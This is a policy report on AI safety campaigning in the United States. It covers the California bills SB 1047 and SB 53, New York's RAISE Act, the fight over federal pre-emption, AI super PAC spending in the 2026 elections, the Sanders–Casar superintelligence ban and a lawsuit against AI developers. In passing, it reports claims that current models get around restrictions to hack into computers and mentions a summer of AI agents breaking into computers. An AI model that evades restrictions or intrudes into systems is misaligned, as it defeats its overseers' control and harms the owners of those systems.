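SB 1047, the California safety bill whose defeat Shockat Adam described to MPs, was the first big test of AI safety campaigners' influence on American law. Each state can pass binding rules for companies that do business there, so campaigners can make progress even when the federal government does nothing. California matters most because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based there. But Congress can override state laws, and companies and investors can spend unlimited sums to elect members who will do so.

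Encode, which has worked on all three of the main state bills, started as a student group. Sneha Revanur founded it in California in 2020, aged 15, to oppose a ballot measure on using algorithms to decide which defendants to release before trial. Encode now sponsors bills, which in California means helping to write them and organising support, while a legislator introduces them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the non-profit behind the 2023 extinction statement, has also sponsored legislation. PauseAI US concentrates on Congress and sends volunteers to meet their representatives' staff. ControlAI's advisers also brief congressional offices.

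### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were Encode, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic power. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, probably more than any existing model had used. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage.

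Wiener weakened the bill in August, partly at Anthropic's suggestion. He dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and limited the attorney general's power to sue a company before any harm had happened. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz remained opposed, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Californian Democrats in Congress. The bill passed anyway, with support from Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the actors' union, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

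Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. Encode and Economic Security California Action were again sponsors, this time with the Secure AI Project, a policy group. In June 2025, New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. Encode supported it, while technology trade groups and investors opposed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after insisting on changes that brought it close to SB 53.

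| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow one | Write, publish and follow one | Write, publish and follow one |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of disaster | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Ability to shut a model down completely | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Audits by outsiders | Every year | None | None |
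| Reporting serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours |
| Largest fines | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Both signed laws lack the strongest parts of SB 1047. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but Wiener removed this requirement shortly before the final votes. The RAISE Act originally banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster, but Hochul's changes removed this ban and cut the fines by 90%. SB 53 puts its main duties on companies with revenue above $500 million a year, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue.

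### Did the weaker bill win because it was weaker?

Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were. This can't be the whole explanation, because SB 53, which he later signed, applies the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations to the computing used to train a model. The more important difference is that SB 53 requires companies to disclose what they are doing about severe risks, while SB 1047 could have made them liable for doing too little.

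The concessions also divided the industry. Anthropic, which had only cautiously accepted SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, so opponents could no longer say that every leading developer thought such a law was unworkable.

Newsom had other reasons to sign, however. After vetoing SB 1047, he appointed a group of academics to advise him on frontier AI, including Fei-Fei Li, a prominent opponent of the bill. In June 2025 the group recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, most of which SB 53 provides. Leading companies had also promised at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, and the European Union was starting to expect similar documents from them. SB 53 therefore mostly required by law what these companies were already doing or had said they would do.

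Even so, these laws are among the clearest cases of safety groups influencing legislation anywhere. The sponsors helped write both Californian bills, so they certainly influenced the wording. They probably influenced adoption too, because nobody else had a comparable bill ready when Newsom's advisers reported. The sponsors gave up a lot, but the result is binding, unlike anything campaigners have won in Britain. An employee can now legally warn the state about a catastrophic risk, and a company that ignores its own published safety plan is breaking the law.

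Some campaigners drew the opposite lesson from the veto. They see no point in making moderate demands, because most of the industry fought SB 1047 even though it would have required far less than a pause. SB 53 was a further compromise and did become law, which is evidence against the strongest version of this view. But if companies accept only rules that require what they already do, a series of compromises might never lead to the rules that campaigners think would prevent a disaster.

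Newsom has since gone further, signing an executive order in September 2026 to speed up a Californian law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). The order came after a summer of AI agents breaking into computers, and while several possible presidential candidates were rushing out AI plans, so it is limited evidence that a modest law makes a stronger one easier to pass.

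Sponsoring these bills also exposed Encode to legal pressure. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, for private messages about SB 53. OpenAI said it was trying to find out who was behind Encode's support for Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. A small non-profit has to spend time and money answering such a demand.

### The fight over federal pre-emption

In May 2025, while both states were still working on their bills, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving federal broadband money. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. Opponents replied that Congress had no federal rules to replace the state laws.

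Opposition to the moratorium was unusually broad. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected, as did hundreds of state legislators from both parties. Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media feared losing laws on chatbots and sexual deepfakes. Musicians wanted to keep a Tennessee law against imitating their voices. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safeguards, also campaigned against the moratorium, partly because it would have blocked the bills in California and New York.

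Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, briefly agreed with Cruz on a five-year version of the moratorium with exceptions for child safety and for artists. She abandoned the deal, saying that it did not protect these groups well enough, and proposed removing the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025. The margin overstates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal once the deal had collapsed.

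AI safety groups can claim only a small part of this victory. Blackburn said she was protecting children and artists, and the Republican governors defending their states' powers made it politically easier for other Republicans to oppose their leaders. The moratorium would probably have failed even without opposition from people worried about extinction. Safety groups still gained a great deal from the result, because a moratorium would have made SB 53 and the RAISE Act largely pointless.

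Supporters of pre-emption tried again, as the Brennan Center (2025) had warned. Republican leaders considered adding it to the annual defence bill in late 2025 but didn't have the votes. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. It directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later. But the order may have given New York more reason to match California's law, which weakened the complaint that state rules conflicted.

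Congress had not passed a national AI law by the elections of November 2026. The dispute by then was more about what Congress would offer in exchange for overriding state laws than about whether to override them. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) describes one bipartisan offer, the FRONTIER Act from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Hashim expects Congress to pass a tougher law early in 2027, with mandatory testing, government approval of the most powerful models and narrower pre-emption.

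Safety groups could gain from such a trade. A federal rule that required approval before release would do far more than SB 53, and most of these groups care more about how strong the rules are than about which government makes them. The danger is that a weak federal law would prevent states from passing stronger ones. Child-safety groups and artists may also want different exceptions, so the coalition that defeated a simple moratorium could split over a more attractive offer.

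### Two networks of election money

Leading the Future is a super PAC set up to change who sits in Congress. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The group wants light regulation and one national standard that overrides state laws. It spends on Democrats through Think Big and on Republicans through American Mission. When it launched, Fortune (2025) reported that the group would align with the views of David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI.

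In its official report for the first quarter of 2026, Leading the Future (2026) declared income of $25.2 million, spending of $13.4 million and $51.1 million in the bank. According to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), it had raised $75.5 million by then. All but about $500,000 of this came from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had together given $25 million.

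In April, the network itself announced a much larger figure of more than $140 million, including affiliated groups (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Official filings can't confirm this total because one affiliate, Build American AI, is a non-profit that does not have to name its donors.

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First to counter Leading the Future. Its parent non-profit, Public First Action, supports more transparency from frontier AI companies and opposes overriding state AI laws. By the end of June 2026, Public First Action said it had raised $80 million, as Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported. Anthropic had given it $20 million in February.

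Public First is therefore not a civil-society group in the same sense as Encode or PauseAI US. Critics suspect that Anthropic funds it to get rules that suit Anthropic. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic stipulated that its millions could not be spent on elections, but money for a non-profit's other work frees more of its remaining funds for campaigns. Public First Action demands transparency from AI companies but doesn't have to name its own donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* found that the group had passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to super PACs.

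### The fight over Alex Bores

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, by Sledge's count, including $21.3 million on Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress in Manhattan. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million on his behalf. Together, these amounts are slightly more than Sledge's figure of $21.3 million. An early Leading the Future advertisement, quoted in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Michigan Public, 2026), warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules".

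Bores came second on 23 June to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act (KERA News, 2026) and also campaigned on AI safety. The result didn't give Leading the Future a member of Congress who opposed such laws. It may have been more useful if the group wanted to frighten other legislators out of writing them, though Public First's spending also showed legislators that they could expect help.

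Neither side's money clearly decided the race. Fortune (2026) noted that Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million of support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. According to KERA News, the advertisements mainly made Bores better known in a crowded field. In an article on Encode AI's website, Carson said he would welcome another fight like it because this one had made AI safety a more prominent issue. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, replied, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." Kovacevich has a point, since Public First outspent its opponent by nearly two to one and its candidate lost.

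### The November results

After the primaries, the industry's network became much more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI staff had rebelled against his donations, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026).

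AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress over the whole cycle. Curi reports that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million by mid-October, but this includes gifts that the $79 million may leave out, so the industry's share can't be calculated by subtracting one from the other. The safety side does not seem to have been heavily outspent, although many campaigners had expected it to be.

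The table covers the Bores primary and the competitive general-election races with the most informative spending. The figures come from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | Leading the Future's side | Safety side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th (Democratic primary) | $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
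| South Carolina Senate | $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | None listed | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | None listed | Flint conceded |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in her primary | $612,000 against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th | None listed | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
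| Alabama 2nd | None listed | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in his primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska Senate | None listed | About $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

Party explains these results better than AI money does. Democrats won all six general-election races in which they had a candidate, whichever network had helped them or their opponents. In Nebraska, where no Democrat ran, the Republican Ricketts beat an independent. In Florida, the only general-election race where the two networks backed opposing candidates, the safety network spent more than three times as much as the other, and its candidate lost.

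The table doesn't support Hashim's claim that safety PACs "won big" or that South Carolina was the only competitive race Leading the Future entered. *AISN #85*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), points to Tomorrow Together, a committee that backs regulation of AI and data centres and won all six of its races. Those wins would be impressive only if its candidates had been in danger of losing.

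The Future of Life Institute also claimed success, with Kleinman (2026) declaring in *Statement* that the "pro-human movement" was winning. Hashim, however, concluded that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in some local contests. In a poll that Hiscott and Hendrycks cite, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more named corruption and the cost of living. Many voters may not have known which advertisements AI money had paid for, since the Texas Tribune (2026) found that most advertisements from AI super PACs didn't mention AI.

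The money could still hurt a candidate who took it. In South Carolina the Democratic candidate, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline". The industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and Democrats in more than 130 races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). The ballot measures are the best evidence that voters acted on their dislike of the AI industry, because voters were deciding on that subject alone. But the measures were about land, power and water, and local residents and environmental groups can claim much more of the credit than groups concerned about extinction.

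Who won the elections may affect AI policy more than why they won. Democrats took control of both the House and the Senate, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). Legislators have also seen that Leading the Future's support does not guarantee a seat, so the group's threats may worry them less.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, had already proposed going much further than any state. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced on 23 September 2026, combines ControlAI's main demand with PauseAI's.

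The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines in two alternative ways. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the first as a system that outperforms people in most cognitive domains or tasks, and the second as one that could work out how to destroy humanity or strip it of power, and then do so. The first definition could be hard to apply because AI systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so someone would have to decide how to count the tasks. The second is closer to what campaigners fear, but nobody could test it safely, which is also true of the definition in ControlAI's British bill.

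The bill would also immediately pause work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. Researchers estimate that OpenAI used about twice that much to train GPT-4, so the bill's threshold is close to the one the Future of Life Institute proposed in its 2023 pause letter. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

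A president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving jobs there unfilled, or end it early by hiring quickly and approving weak rules. The bill also covers only the United States, so it raises the same worry about foreign developers as Alex Sobel's bill in Britain. It would be far more powerful than Sobel's, however, because many of the companies campaigners most want to restrain are American.

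The most detailed criticism came from Del Schlangen in Reason, a libertarian magazine. Schlangen objects to the bill's list of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can already automate such research and get around restrictions to hack into computers, so by their account the bill would outlaw existing models. Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

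Schlangen seems right that the bill covers more than its title suggests. Supporters could answer that this is its purpose. On 5 November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, mainly because AI was helping with the research. If AI that improves AI is the most likely route to superintelligence, a law that applied only once superintelligence appeared would come too late. But the sponsors should then say openly that they want to ban some current products, and voters who support the bill in a one-sentence poll question may not realise that it would ban them.

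The bill shares the unusual term "precursors" with ControlAI's British bill, published about two weeks earlier, and both texts list hacking and automated AI research. These similarities suggest that ideas from safety groups influenced the wording, though they don't show who passed those ideas on. Sanders also had his own reasons to take up the subject. He had been warning about the power of AI companies for months, and in June he had proposed taxing their stock to create a public wealth fund.

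Employees of AI companies, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, also endorsed the bill. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that progressives see it as a top priority for Congress and for possible presidential candidates. ABC News considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

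The Democratic majorities improve its chances, but not by enough. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 seats, some of them held by members far less radical than Sanders. Trump would also have to sign the bill, or two-thirds of each chamber would have to override his veto. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would only restrict AI from improving itself without limit, and he thinks some Republicans might support it. Wiener similarly came back with a narrower bill after the veto of SB 1047. A narrow ban on automated AI research would still slow the leading companies much more than SB 53 does, so they would have more reason to fight it.

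### Asking a court to stop development

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that month that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

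The warnings may embarrass the companies, whose lawyers will find it hard to call a danger imaginary when their chief executives have described it in public. But the case does not fit easily under California's unfair competition law. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under that law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they complain about. The state's supreme court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to deal with a threat to its mission, which may help Public Citizen. The judge would then have to accept that building a model can be an unfair business practice before the model has harmed anyone. Judges are also usually reluctant to settle questions that legislators are still debating.

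Even if the plaintiffs do not win an order to stop, they could demand internal documents about what the companies knew of the risks, provided the case survives the first attempts to dismiss it. Legislators could then use anything that became public.

Public Citizen, a consumer group that Ralph Nader founded in 1971, long predates AI safety campaigns. But its lawsuit draws on a kind of evidence that safety groups have worked to collect, such as the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed.
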